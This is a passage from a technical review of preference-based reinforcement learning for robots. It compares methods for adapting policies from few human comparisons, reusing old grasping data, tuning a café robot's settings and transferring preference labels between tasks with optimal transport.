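Ten questions can divide the total volume by at most 1,024, if each one halves it. Each candidate starts with a volume of 56, so ten questions can separate at most $1{,}024/56 \approx 18.3$ candidates with certainty, and Ren and colleagues therefore set the pool at 18. Allowing for errors greatly lowers the limit, which would be 93 candidates with one error and 1,024 with none.

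Eighteen candidates may be enough for a task that varies only in direction. If they were random directions on a circle, the nearest one would miss the user's direction by about 9 degrees on average, which is probably fine for walking across a room. Eighteen may be too few for a task that varies in several independent ways, such as direction, speed and step height, because the gaps between candidates would be much larger.

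The certainty also depends on conditions that the experiments only partly meet. The preference predictor must be right, the 100 pairs must include evenly balanced questions, and no more than two answers can be wrong. Ren and colleagues' scripted labeller had a 20% chance of answering each question wrongly. That averages two errors in ten answers, but about 32% of runs have more than two. In those runs ANOLE still returns the candidate with the fewest mismatches, but it is not guaranteed to be the right one.

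### How well ANOLE works

The tests used six standard families of locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Simulated body | What differs between tasks | Meta-training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Forwards or backwards | 2 million |
| Half-cheetah | Target speed | 1 million |
| Two-legged walker | Target speed | 2 million |
| Four-legged "ant" | Forwards or backwards | 4 million |
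| Four-legged "ant" | Direction | 5 million |
| Four-legged "ant" | Target location | 5 million |

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE against four alternatives, each using ten comparisons. Two kept ANOLE's training and candidate pool but chose questions differently. "Greedy binary search" ignored every candidate with a mismatch when it picked the next question, and the other picked pairs at random. The remaining two were versions of Rakelly et al.'s algorithm with an inference network that took comparisons as input instead of rewards. One of these was trained on comparisons that included deliberate mistakes.

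With 20% errors, ANOLE did clearly better than greedy and random questioning. Even random questions did better than both versions of Rakelly et al.'s algorithm. Much of the gain therefore came from counting mismatches over a pool of candidates rather than from the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that Rakelly et al.'s inference network couldn't extract useful information about the task from two-way choices. But Ren and colleagues adapted that network for comparisons themselves, so a better design might narrow the difference.

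The two forwards-or-backwards families are a weak test of search because each has only two possible tasks. If each answer were 80% reliable, a majority of ten answers would identify the right task about 98% of the time. The families with a continuous range of speeds, directions or locations are more informative.

When the labeller made no mistakes, greedy search did as well as ANOLE. With errors, greedy search did worse, and the gap grew as Ren and colleagues raised the error rate from 10% to 30%. ANOLE also got worse, but by much less. This fits the theory, since an early mistake leads greedy search to use its remaining questions on the wrong candidates.

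The results depend a good deal on the kind of mistakes people make. Ren and colleagues also tested a labeller that errs mostly when two segments have nearly equal rewards, a common assumption in this field. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, so this labeller rarely erred, and choosing questions greedily or at random worked about as well as ANOLE. Berlekamp's volume is useful when people make mistakes on obvious pairs, for example by misunderstanding the question or clicking on the wrong clip.

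A human participant answered the questions for three of the families, the two forwards-or-backwards ones and the ant with a variable direction. Each family had 20 runs of ten comparisons. The participant's error rate averaged 6.2%, and the policies did better than they had with the scripted labeller, whose error rate was 20%. If the participant's errors are independent, only about 2% of runs would contain more than two, so allowing for two errors per run looks generous.

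But the participant had an unusually simple job, because the screen plotted the robot's path in two dimensions next to the goal direction that the researchers had assigned. Someone judging videos of a robot against their own goal could easily make more mistakes. The human test also included only ANOLE, and at an error rate of 6.2%, greedy search might not have done much worse.

### Arranging tasks so that closeness predicts preference

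ANOLE depends on a separate network to determine what each candidate implies about a pair of clips. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, introduce POEM, which instead arranges the embeddings so that their positions carry this information. POEM trains an encoder, which turns a task's data into an embedding, and a decoder, which turns an embedding into a policy.

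The arrangement has to satisfy a condition on every three tasks. Let $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their embeddings, $S$ a measure of similarity, and $\tau_0(\pi_i^*)$ the behaviour that results when the best policy for task $i$ runs on task 0. Then

$$S(z_0, z_1) \ge S(z_0, z_2) \iff \tau_0(\pi_1^*) \succ \tau_0(\pi_2^*).$$

Task 1 is closer than task 2 to task 0 if and only if someone who wants task 0 done would rather watch the task 1 expert than the task 2 expert.

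Running in different directions gives a simple example. Suppose the reward is speed towards the target and each policy runs at 2 metres per second. A policy that is 30 degrees off target earns 1.73 per second, one that is 80 degrees off earns 0.35, and one that is 150 degrees off loses 1.73. The order of preference is the same as the order of closeness in angle, so placing the tasks around a circle satisfies the condition. Other families of tasks have no such obvious map. Xu and Zhu prove that a suitable encoder exists, and they train theirs with four losses:

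- A Kullback–Leibler loss, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution.
- A reward loss trains the network to reconstruct each source task's true reward from its embedding.
- A policy loss trains the decoder to reproduce the best policy for each source task.
- A preference loss enforces the ordering. It takes three source tasks, runs the best policies for two of them on the third, and checks which does better. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that result, with similarities between embeddings in place of summed rewards.

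On a new task, each question asks the labeller to compare the behaviour of two candidate embeddings. If the labeller prefers the first, the right embedding should lie closer to the first than to the second, and POEM can discard the candidates closer to the second. It picks the pair for which the less informative answer leaves the fewest candidates. In the running example, comparing north with south would eliminate half the circle. Ten correct answers, each halving the range, would narrow 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

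Xu and Zhu also prove a theorem about how quickly the search closes in. Write $p_0(z^*)$ for the initial probability density at the correct embedding and $p_k(z^*)$ for the density after $k$ answers. If the labeller's error is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$p_k(z^*) \ge \frac{p_0(z^*)}{C_1 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k + C_2 \log \frac{1 + 2\epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With no errors, the second term in the denominator vanishes, the guaranteed density doubles with every answer, and the candidates converge on the correct embedding. With errors, the second term stays the same however many questions the labeller answers, so the guarantee levels off. The logarithm is 0.41 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.85 for $\epsilon = 0.2$, which means that doubling the error roughly halves the density that the theorem can eventually guarantee.

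The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of $0.5 + \epsilon$ when the difference in similarity equals this same logarithm. This suggests that the theorem covers mistakes on close pairs, whereas ANOLE was designed to handle mistakes on any pair.

Besides some technical conditions on the mappings, the theorem assumes that the embeddings follow a normal distribution exactly, that they satisfy the ordering condition, and that the decoder produces the best policy for every task. In practice, the four losses only push the networks towards these properties. The proof is good evidence that the search procedure makes sense, but it can't show that a particular trained encoder has put an unfamiliar task in the right place.

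Xu and Zhu tested POEM on a half-cheetah and an ant with different target speeds, a humanoid with different target directions, and ML10, a part of Meta-World with ten kinds of manipulation task for training and five others for testing. Each test used up to ten comparisons. They describe the results as a substantial improvement over the methods they compared it with. In their plain-language summary, they make the slightly weaker claim that POEM performs as well as or better than existing methods, with much less human input.

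ML10 is the most interesting of the four because a new object and a new action are a bigger change than a new speed. However, Xu and Zhu measured accumulated reward on ML10, and a Meta-World arm can collect a fair amount of reward by moving towards the right object without finishing the task. These results therefore don't establish that ten comparisons are enough to get the arm to open a drawer. With only ten kinds of training task, there is also no strong reason to expect one of the learned behaviours to suit an eleventh.

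### What the source tasks must provide

In their main experiments, ANOLE and POEM use the true reward function of every source task to train the policy and to label the comparisons that train ANOLE's preference predictor and POEM's ordering. Both methods also need millions of simulated steps. Ren and colleagues ran 4 million in a day on one ordinary graphics card, but running that many on a physical robot would be very slow. Both methods assume that the target task comes from the same distribution as the source tasks.

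ANOLE also assumes that only the reward changes between tasks. The body, the objects and the physics must stay the same, so it cannot adjust to a heavier load or a slippery floor. Ren and colleagues suggest adding a module that infers such changes. They also point out that stored clips might then show motions that are no longer possible, and nobody knows how people would judge those.

The need for written rewards seems the easiest of these to relax. In an additional experiment, Ren and colleagues meta-trained ANOLE's policy on rewards learned from comparisons on the source tasks. ANOLE still did much better than the versions of Rakelly et al.'s algorithm that trained on the true rewards. However, a scripted labeller supplied those comparisons.

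Dong and colleagues also train without rewards, and their transformer needs at most three trajectories with preference labels from the target task, but the amount of labeling depends on the version. With a label at every step, one 100-step trajectory in their navigation task contains 100 comparisons. The version that compares whole trajectories has only one label for two trajectories. A single label can't carry much information, so much of it probably comes from the recorded trajectories. For the robot arm, Dong and colleagues built the training data from policies that had reached 30% and 80% of the best performance on each task, and such recordings already show roughly where the target is. Someone with a new task would first have to obtain recordings of similar quality. The Meta-World test was also limited to reaching for different points in space.

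*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing the source tasks. Its method, FB-PbRL, pre-trains on recordings of a robot exploring, with no rewards, labels or defined tasks. It learns a backward network $B$, which turns each state into a vector, and a forward network $F$, which turns a state, an action and an embedding $z$ into another vector. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how often the agent will visit state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for $z$, counting later visits less.

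These two networks provide an embedding for any reward function that the backward vectors can represent. The embedding is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the recordings, and the policy picks the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. A user who only answers comparisons supplies no $r(s)$, so Yang and colleagues search for $z$ directly. They average the backward vectors over each segment, giving $\bar B(A)$ and $\bar B(B)$ for segments $A$ and $B$, and use the Bradley–Terry formula with $z^\top \bar B(A)$ and $z^\top \bar B(B)$ in place of the summed rewards. Fitting $z$ means finding a direction that points towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones. With the networks fixed, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

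Searching for $z$ alone was often not enough. With 2,000 scripted comparisons, it averaged 533 points out of 1,000 on four tasks with a simulated walker, compared with 254 for the best competing method. On four tasks in which a point had to reach a corner, it averaged 69, compared with 338 for the best competitor. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tune both networks on the target task's comparisons as well, which raised the averages to 763 and 571. Pre-training without a task produces a very general set of behaviours, and the right embedding may correspond to behaviour that the networks have learned poorly.

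FB-PbRL also needs many more comparisons than ANOLE or POEM. Reducing the number from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by about 10% on four tasks with a four-legged robot. That is a good result for ordinary preference learning, but 200 is still 20 times as many comparisons as ANOLE uses. One likely reason is that FB-PbRL has a larger space to search. Its embedding typically has a few hundred numbers, while ANOLE's has five and is learned from tasks that someone had already defined. FB-PbRL has no source tasks from which to learn what users tend to want, so it has to get that information from the comparisons.

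The recordings must also cover the places that matter for the new task. Even the fine-tuned version scored only 6 points on one of the four corner tasks, compared with 598 to 927 on the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to uneven exploration, which left too little data from the areas the agent needed to learn about.

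## Reusing a trained policy and its stored data

A laboratory that has trained a robot for one task usually still has the policy and the recordings of the robot's attempts. Both can be reused in the next round of training. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from experiments that used ordinary rewards rather than people's comparisons of clips.

### Grasping under changed conditions

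In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) worked with a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin using camera images. Its network first learned from records of 580,000 real grasps on 1,000 objects, then kept learning while the robot made another 28,000 grasps. The network is a Q-function, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given state, and the robot picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward depended on whether each grasp succeeded, not on anyone's judgment of how the robot did it.

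The robot succeeded on 96% of its attempts with unfamiliar test objects, and on 86% with a harder set of six. The researchers then changed its surroundings until it began to fail. Small changes did nothing. Moving the gripper 5 cm to the side had no effect, for example, but moving it 10 cm roughly halved the success rate. They settled on five changes that caused trouble, and adapted the robot to each one as follows:

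1. Let the old policy attempt the task under the new conditions, and record up to 800 grasps. The robot made about 100 an hour.
2. Start from all the weights of the old network.
3. Continue the original training algorithm for 500,000 updates at a quarter of the original learning rate, drawing examples from the old and new recordings with equal probability.
4. Test the result on the robot, with at least 50 grasps.

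The algorithm can reuse the old recordings because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Training samples equally from the old and new data, so with 800 new grasps and some 600,000 old ones, it draws each new grasp more than 700 times as often as each old one.

| Change | Before | 25 grasps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
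| Checkerboard pattern under the objects | 50% | 67% | 48% | 71% | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| Harsh halogen light | 32% | 23% | 16% | 52% | 44% | 58% | 63% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer and much narrower | 75% | 93% | 67% | 80% | 51% | 90% | 69% |
| Gripper 10 cm to the side | 43% | 73% | 50% | 60% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 43% | 65% | 65% | 58% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 81% | 84% | 78% | 93% | 89% |

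Four of the five changes showed a clear gain after 800 grasps. The largest was for the displaced gripper, from 43% to 98% (another table in the paper puts the starting rate at 47%). The longer gripper ended slightly worse than it began. The paper still reports an 18-point gain for it, because the reported figure for each change is the best of six results, which in this case came after 25 grasps.

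The results in between are very uneven. A test of 50 grasps can easily be off by 13 percentage points, but that doesn't explain why success fell from 93% to 51% as the data increased. Julian and colleagues describe the results with 200 grasps or fewer as unstable. One difficulty is knowing when to stop training. In one run with the displaced gripper, success climbed until about 500,000 updates, then collapsed to below its starting level and never recovered. Nothing in the training data indicates that this will happen, so someone has to keep testing the policy on the robot.

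Starting from random weights and training on 800 new grasps gave success rates of 0% to 37%. Starting from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs gave 0% to 47%, and the robot never succeeded when the researchers froze that network's image-processing layers. Those layers apparently have to change even when the new task differs only mechanically. They changed substantially after the gripper was moved, probably because the robot's hand then appeared in a different part of the picture.

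Both comparisons used the same number of updates and the same low learning rate as the main method. These settings suit a trained network much better than an untrained one. The comparisons are good evidence that the old weights save a lot of training, but they do not show what a full-length training run on all the recordings could achieve.

The paper also reports that adaptation used less than 0.2% of the data needed to learn the task from scratch. That figure counts only the new grasps, but half the data in every update came from the old ones. Every test on the real robot included the old recordings. In a simulation where the robot had to switch from opaque to semi-transparent blocks, it learned faster when a larger share of the data was new. So the case for keeping the weights is strong, but the paper gives little evidence that the recordings were necessary.

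### What changes when the reward is a preference

Wang and colleagues (2024) cite this work as an example of data reuse in robot fine-tuning, but object that it assumes access to the source data. The approach is attractive for preference learning because, as with the pre-trained feeding policy, the robot already has the basic skill.

Success meant the same thing under the halogen lamp as before, whereas a new preference changes which behaviour is good. Every old recording is still labelled with a reward for the old goal.

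Suppose the robot can grasp things quickly or slowly, and that either kind of successful grasp earned a reward of 1. A new user prefers slow grasps, and a reward model fitted to this user's comparisons gives 1 for a slow grasp and 0.2 for a fast one. If half the grasps in both sets of recordings are fast, sampling equally from both sets trains the Q-function towards 1 for slow grasps and 0.6 for fast ones, a gap of 0.4 instead of the 0.8 in the user's reward model.

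The problem gets worse as the robot improves, because the new recordings contain fewer fast grasps to correct the old ones. If fast grasps make up 90% of the old recordings and 10% of the new ones, the estimate for a fast grasp rises to 0.92, and the preference almost disappears.

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the reward of every old recording with the new reward model, as PEBBLE already does with an agent's own past experience. This takes computation but no extra labels, provided that three conditions hold:

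- The laboratory must have kept the states and actions, and not just a note of whether each grasp succeeded.
- The recordings must contain whatever the user cares about. A camera image may not show how hard the gripper squeezed.
- The reward model must be accurate on the old behaviour, so some of the comparisons should include old clips.

The new reward would also have to keep a term for success, since fine-tuning on preferences alone can damage the original skill.

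### Whether the robot still needs the old recordings

Keeping old recordings can serve two purposes: steadying learning on the new task and preserving earlier skills. Recent work reaches a different conclusion about each.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines why earlier methods collapsed when they no longer had the recordings. Many methods that learn from fixed recordings are designed to be pessimistic, giving low values to actions that the recordings don't contain. Once the robot starts to practise, it meets unfamiliar situations, and their low values reduce the estimates for the situations that lead to them. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost its skill. Continuing to train on the old recordings keeps the estimates stable.

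The replacement method first runs the trained policy for 5,000 steps without learning, then continues training from this new data using a standard algorithm with no built-in pessimism. On a real robot arm inserting a peg, it raised success from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the initial data. A rival method that kept the recordings but started with an untrained network scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes. Because the two methods differ in both the stored data and the starting network, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. In simulation, though, the new method also matched or beat methods that kept both the trained networks and the recordings.

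Julian and colleagues also first let the old policy collect data under the new conditions, so their robot might have performed just as well without the 600,000 old grasps.

But discarding the recordings isn't always right. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the average reward in the recordings with the average reward the trained policy earns, then protecting whichever is better. They tested this rule in 63 simulated settings. It was right in 45 and gave the opposite of the right answer in only three. In the 23 settings where the recordings were better, methods built around them performed better in 19.

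For a new preference, both averages would have to be calculated with the new reward, and the result could easily change. For example, a policy trained to grasp fast may score badly with a user who likes slow grasps, while the old recordings contain many slow grasps.

The old Q-function looks less worth keeping. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning the same trained policy with a pre-trained Q-function and with a random one, on six simulated manipulation tasks. Pre-training the Q-function gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes did harm. Training several policies on the recordings and filling an empty data store with fresh attempts from all of them improved performance by an average of 26% over ordinary pre-training. The recordings were needed only to train those policies.

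The task and its reward stayed the same in all three studies. None tested a change of preference, which would presumably make an old Q-function even less useful.

Some laboratories still keep the source data when they train real robots. *RoboFFT* (2026) combines new attempts with the original human demonstrations after each round of offline training, to stop the policy from drifting from reliable behaviour. After a final stage of online practice, its robot picked up an eggplant in all 20 trials.

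There is more reason to keep some data when the robot must retain its earlier skills. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught real robots five single-arm tasks in sequence and, separately, five two-arm tasks. They used a vision-language-action model, a large pre-trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When they trained on each task's demonstrations alone, the final average scores were 31.4 out of 100 for the single-arm tasks and 38.3 for the two-arm tasks. Mixing in some earlier demonstrations raised both to 97.2.

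Keeping 2% of the demonstrations largely prevented forgetting on the single-arm tasks. By the paper's formula, that is at most ten demonstrations shared among all the earlier tasks. Replaying them in about a fifth of the training batches worked best. Replaying them in half, the proportion used in the 2020 grasping experiments, preserved the old skills even better but made new ones harder to learn. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found in simulation that storing 2% also greatly reduced forgetting. With nothing stored, success on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average.

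Both of these experiments used imitation, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on a series of simulated tasks and found almost no forgetting, even without stored data. Adding replay didn't help. They combined a large pre-trained model with on-policy reinforcement learning, which learns only from the current policy's own attempts, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Average forgetting rose from 0.3 to 79 percentage points when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, and to 41 when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

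Hu and colleagues attribute part of this to how on-policy learning works. It changes the probability of actions the policy already tries, whereas imitation can push the policy towards actions it would never have chosen.

This seems promising for preference learning, which also trains policies by reinforcement, although PEBBLE's loop isn't on-policy because it reuses past experience. Collecting fresh attempts is also slow outside a simulator. One of the models trained on about 50,000 attempts, which would take 500 hours at the pace of the 2020 grasping robot.

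### Choosing a behaviour instead of retraining

A robot doesn't need retraining or old recordings if its policy already covers the preferences users are likely to have. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) built such a policy for a wheeled robot that delivers drinks in a café, in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*. The policy takes seven numbers as extra input, three that define parts of the reward and four that limit the robot's movement.

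| Setting | Range in training | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a collision or emergency stop | −1 to 0 | −0.91 |
| Shortest acceptable time to collision with another agent | 0 to 4 s | 3.53 s |
| Reward for going below that time | −1 to 0 | −0.99 |
| Maximum speed | 0.33 to 1.2 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.5 to 2 m/s² | 0.45 m/s² |
| Maximum turning speed | 0.33 to 1.2 rad/s | 0.38 rad/s |
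| Turning acceleration | 0.25π to π rad/s² | 0.97π rad/s² |

(The chosen acceleration is below the stated minimum, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.)

These seven numbers work much like the task embedding in ANOLE, except that engineers chose each number's meaning in advance. During training, ten simulated robots moved through the same maze, each with settings drawn randomly at the start of the episode, so the network had to learn how to behave under any combination. Choi and colleagues compared this policy with others that were each trained for one fixed combination. The flexible policy earned more reward in 12 of 27 tests and about the same on average.

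People then chose the settings through comparisons. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the summed rewards with one score for each combination of settings. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers, estimates this score. Running it 50 times gives an average score and a standard deviation for each combination.

In each question, people compare two combinations. One is among those with the highest average scores, and the other is among those with the highest sums of average and standard deviation. By that sum, a combination with an average of 0.7 and a deviation of 0.8 (1.5 in total) ranks above one with an average of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.2 (1.2 in total). People therefore also see options whose scores the network predicts with little certainty but that might turn out to be very good.

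Five people answered 20 questions each. They preferred the final choice to random settings in 27 of 30 comparisons in simulation and in 28 of 30 with videos of the real robot in a café. Random settings are a weak baseline, and a sensible default chosen by an engineer would have been a harder test. The same five people provided the training answers and the final judgements. They had agreed beforehand on what a good café robot should do, and the method doesn't model differences between them.

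The approach has some practical advantages over learning a new reward. Dance and Choi (2020) point out that users don't have to wait for the robot to retrain between questions. A maximum speed is also a firm limit, which is hard to enforce through a reward. The same robot could also switch from one combination for carrying full cups to another for bringing back dirty ones.

In return, the engineers must write the reward terms, build a simulator and choose the range of each setting before anyone answers a question. Here, the ranges came from an expert's guesses. The robot's sensing is also limited, so the reward for keeping clear of other agents depends only on those within 3 metres, a distance the robot covers in 2.9 seconds at the chosen top speed. Raising the acceptable time from 3 seconds to 4 therefore makes no difference at full speed, even though both values are within the permitted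 range.

Other preferences have no setting. A café owner might want the robot to pass people on the right, or to avoid driving between two people who are talking. The robot's behaviour might happen to vary in these ways, but the owner cannot ask for them directly through their answers. Adding such a preference would mean writing a new reward term, perhaps giving the robot more information about the people around it, and repeating the training in simulation.

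## Transferring preference labels to an unlabelled task

A laboratory may also have comparisons from an earlier task. Each compares two clips of that task, so it can't directly train a reward model for a new task. But if software can work out which old clip corresponds to each new clip, it can copy the labels across. For example, if a person preferred clip C to clip A on the old task, and the software matches C to a new clip Q and A to a new clip P, it records that Q is better than P, although nobody has judged either. Such a label is called a pseudo-label. Learning the new task from pseudo-labels, with no human labels on the task itself, is called zero-shot preference transfer.

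### Matching behaviours by the distances between them

The usual tool for this matching is optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least work. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The solution is a transport plan, a table of how much of each item in one set goes to each item in the other.

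Ordinary optimal transport needs a distance between every old clip and every new one. Clips of different tasks may have no sensible distance between them, because a button's position and a window's position are different measurements, and two robots may not have the same number of joints. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance does not need these distances, because it uses only the distances within each set. Computing it means finding the plan that best matches close pairs in one set to close pairs in the other, and distant pairs to distant pairs.

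Take three invented clips of a robot pressing a button (A, B and C) and three of a robot opening a window (P, Q and R), with these distances:

| Button clips | Distance | Window clips | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | P and R | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | R and Q | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | P and Q | 3 |

Matching A to P, B to R and C to Q makes every distance agree. Matching A to P, B to Q and C to R pairs a distance of 1 with one of 3 and a distance of 3 with one of 1, so the squared differences add up to 8. The software therefore selects the first matching, and the label "C is preferred to A" becomes the pseudo-label "Q is preferred to P".

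In general, a clip can correspond partly to several others. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that links source clip $x_i$ to target clip $y_j$, and $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the distances within the two sets, the plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big(d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big)^2 \, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}.$$

This calculation doesn't use the labels. In the example, the reversed match (A to Q, B to R and C to P) has a mismatch of only 2, and it is worse than the other match only because B is closer to A than to C. If B were halfway between A and C, and R halfway between P and Q, both matches would fit perfectly, and one of them would reverse every label.

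*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses optimal transport, but spreads labels within a single task by matching unlabelled pairs of segments to labelled ones. This is easier than transferring labels between tasks because all the segments share the same goal.

### PEARL: from six labelled pairs to a new task

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, applied Gromov–Wasserstein matching to preference labels from a different task. Their procedure works on stored recordings of the target task:

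1. Take four source segments and a preference label for each of the six possible pairs. On Meta-World, two segments come from a policy that can do the task and two from random actions.
2. Sort the target segments into two clusters of similar behaviour, and draw two segments from each cluster.
3. Calculate the distances within each set of four and solve for the transport plan.
4. Give each target pair a weighted sum of the source labels, then convert it to 0 or 1.
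5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new target segments to collect more pseudo-labels.
6. Fit a reward model to the pseudo-labels, use it to assign rewards to the target recordings, and train a policy on them offline.

The sum in step 4 is

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'}),$$

where $z$ is 0 if the first segment of a pair is better and 1 if the second is. Each target segment has a quarter of the total weight, so the sum can't exceed 1/16 even if every matching source label is 1. Liu and colleagues therefore stretch the results to run from 0 to 1 before rounding them.

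Many pseudo-labels are wrong, and a single reversed label can push an ordinary reward model strongly in the wrong direction. PEARL's reward model predicts a normal distribution for the reward at each step, described by its average and spread. Its loss combines cross-entropy on the averages with cross-entropy on five rewards drawn at random from each distribution. Training on the random draws alone would shrink the spread to almost nothing, so the loss also penalizes a spread that is too small.

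The table compares this reward model, trained on pseudo-labels, with an ordinary one trained on 100 to 1,000 scripted labels from the target task. The last two rows use Robomimic, a set of robot demonstrations by people with different levels of skill.

| Source task | Target task | Correct pseudo-labels | Success with pseudo-labels | Success with scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Window Open | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
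| Faucet Close | Window Open | 87.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Button Press | Door Close | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Faucet Close | Door Close | 72.0% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Button Press | Drawer Open | 76.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Faucet Close | Drawer Open | 77.0% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Button Press | Sweep Into | 69.5% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Faucet Close | Sweep Into | 68.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Square | Can | 70.0% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
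| Square | Lift | 63.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

On average, 74.9% of the pseudo-labels were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Policies trained on them still succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for scripted labels. With an ordinary reward model trained on the same pseudo-labels, the success rate was 71.2%, so allowing for wrong labels helped. The matching helped much more, since PEARL reached 84.0% on the Meta-World tasks and a simpler method that compared source and target trajectories directly reached only 38.1%.

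Results varied a lot between runs. With Button Press as the source and Door Close as the target, the ordinary reward model averaged 59.6% success over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so some runs must have succeeded nearly always and others hardly ever. PEARL's reward model reduced the standard deviation to 29.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in reinforcement learning and the lack of target labels, but it would also appear if the matches were sometimes reversed.

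### What PEARL needs from the target task

Six source labels are very few, but PEARL also needs good recordings of the target task. For Meta-World, Liu and colleagues took these from PEBBLE agents that had learned the target task from 2,000 to 8,000 scripted comparisons. The recordings therefore contained both early failures and later, more competent behaviour. A laboratory with a new task would have no such agent and would have to get competent behaviour from another source, such as human demonstrations.

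PEARL must also identify which target cluster contains the good behaviour, using only distances. Suppose, for simplicity, that every good segment is equally far from every bad one. The match then depends on the distances among the good segments and among the bad ones. For example, the two good segments might be 1 apart in the source task and 2 apart in the target task, and the two bad ones 3 apart in the source and 4 apart in the target. The squared differences then add up to $1 + 1 = 2$ for the correct match and $(1-4)^2 + (3-2)^2 = 10$ for the reversed one.

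If the good target segments are instead 4 apart and the bad ones 2 apart, the correct match has a total of 10 and the reversed match 2, so PEARL selects the reversed match and gets every comparison between good and bad behaviour backwards. In this simple case, PEARL works only if good behaviour is more uniform than bad behaviour in both tasks, or less uniform in both. That is often plausible, since experts tend to do much the same thing each time and random movements vary. But this condition depends on the recordings and has little to do with what anyone prefers.

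Other results suggest that the source labels contribute little. Changing the source task did not affect pseudo-label accuracy on Window Open, and changed it by at most six points on any Meta-World target. Using 8 or 16 source segments instead of 4 brought no consistent improvement. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the tasks were more alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and a measure of the distance between tasks. But they had only ten pairs of tasks, and the two Meta-World sources were almost equally far from each target, so the correlation may instead reflect that good and bad behaviour are easier to separate on some targets. The method also did worse when the tasks differed more, as in simulated locomotion.

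### PrefO2O: matching in a learned space

PEARL calculates distances from raw states and actions, so a large but unimportant difference, such as where the drawer stands, can dominate the match. PrefO2O, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, first learns a representation that is meant to leave out such differences. It trains three networks together on the labelled source tasks:

- A **trajectory encoder** turns each segment into a short vector. Every task has its own small input layer, which converts that robot's measurements to a common size, and all the tasks share the remaining layers.
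- A **preference autoencoder** works on pairs. It takes the difference between the two segments' vectors, compresses it, and tries to rebuild it. Training also requires that the compressed vector predict the human label and that these vectors have similar averages and spreads across the source tasks.
- A **reward model** learns from the same labels to score segment vectors. It gives the target task a reward to start from, which Wang and colleagues call a reward prior.

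On the target task, the robot practises using PEBBLE's loop, but the software supplies the labels instead of a human labeller. PrefO2O continues to train the encoder and the reward model but freezes the autoencoder, so that the space in which it matches pairs does not change. It then uses Gromov–Wasserstein matching between labelled source pairs and unlabelled target pairs. Each source pair passes on its label directly, whereas PEARL matches single segments and has to combine their labels afterwards. A weighted vote determines the pseudo-label.

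Each pseudo-label also gets a confidence weight. Write $p_j$ for the winning label's share of the vote on target pair $j$, $D_j$ for the autoencoder's error in rebuilding that pair, and $\bar D$ for its average error on source pairs. The weight is

$$w_j = p_j \, e^{-D_j/\bar D}.$$

Suppose 70% of the vote favours the first segment. If the rebuilding error equals the source average, the weight is $0.7 \times 0.37 = 0.26$. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.03, so the pair has very little influence on the reward model. PrefO2O also starts with batches in which 80% of the pairs resemble the source pairs, then gradually includes more unfamiliar ones.

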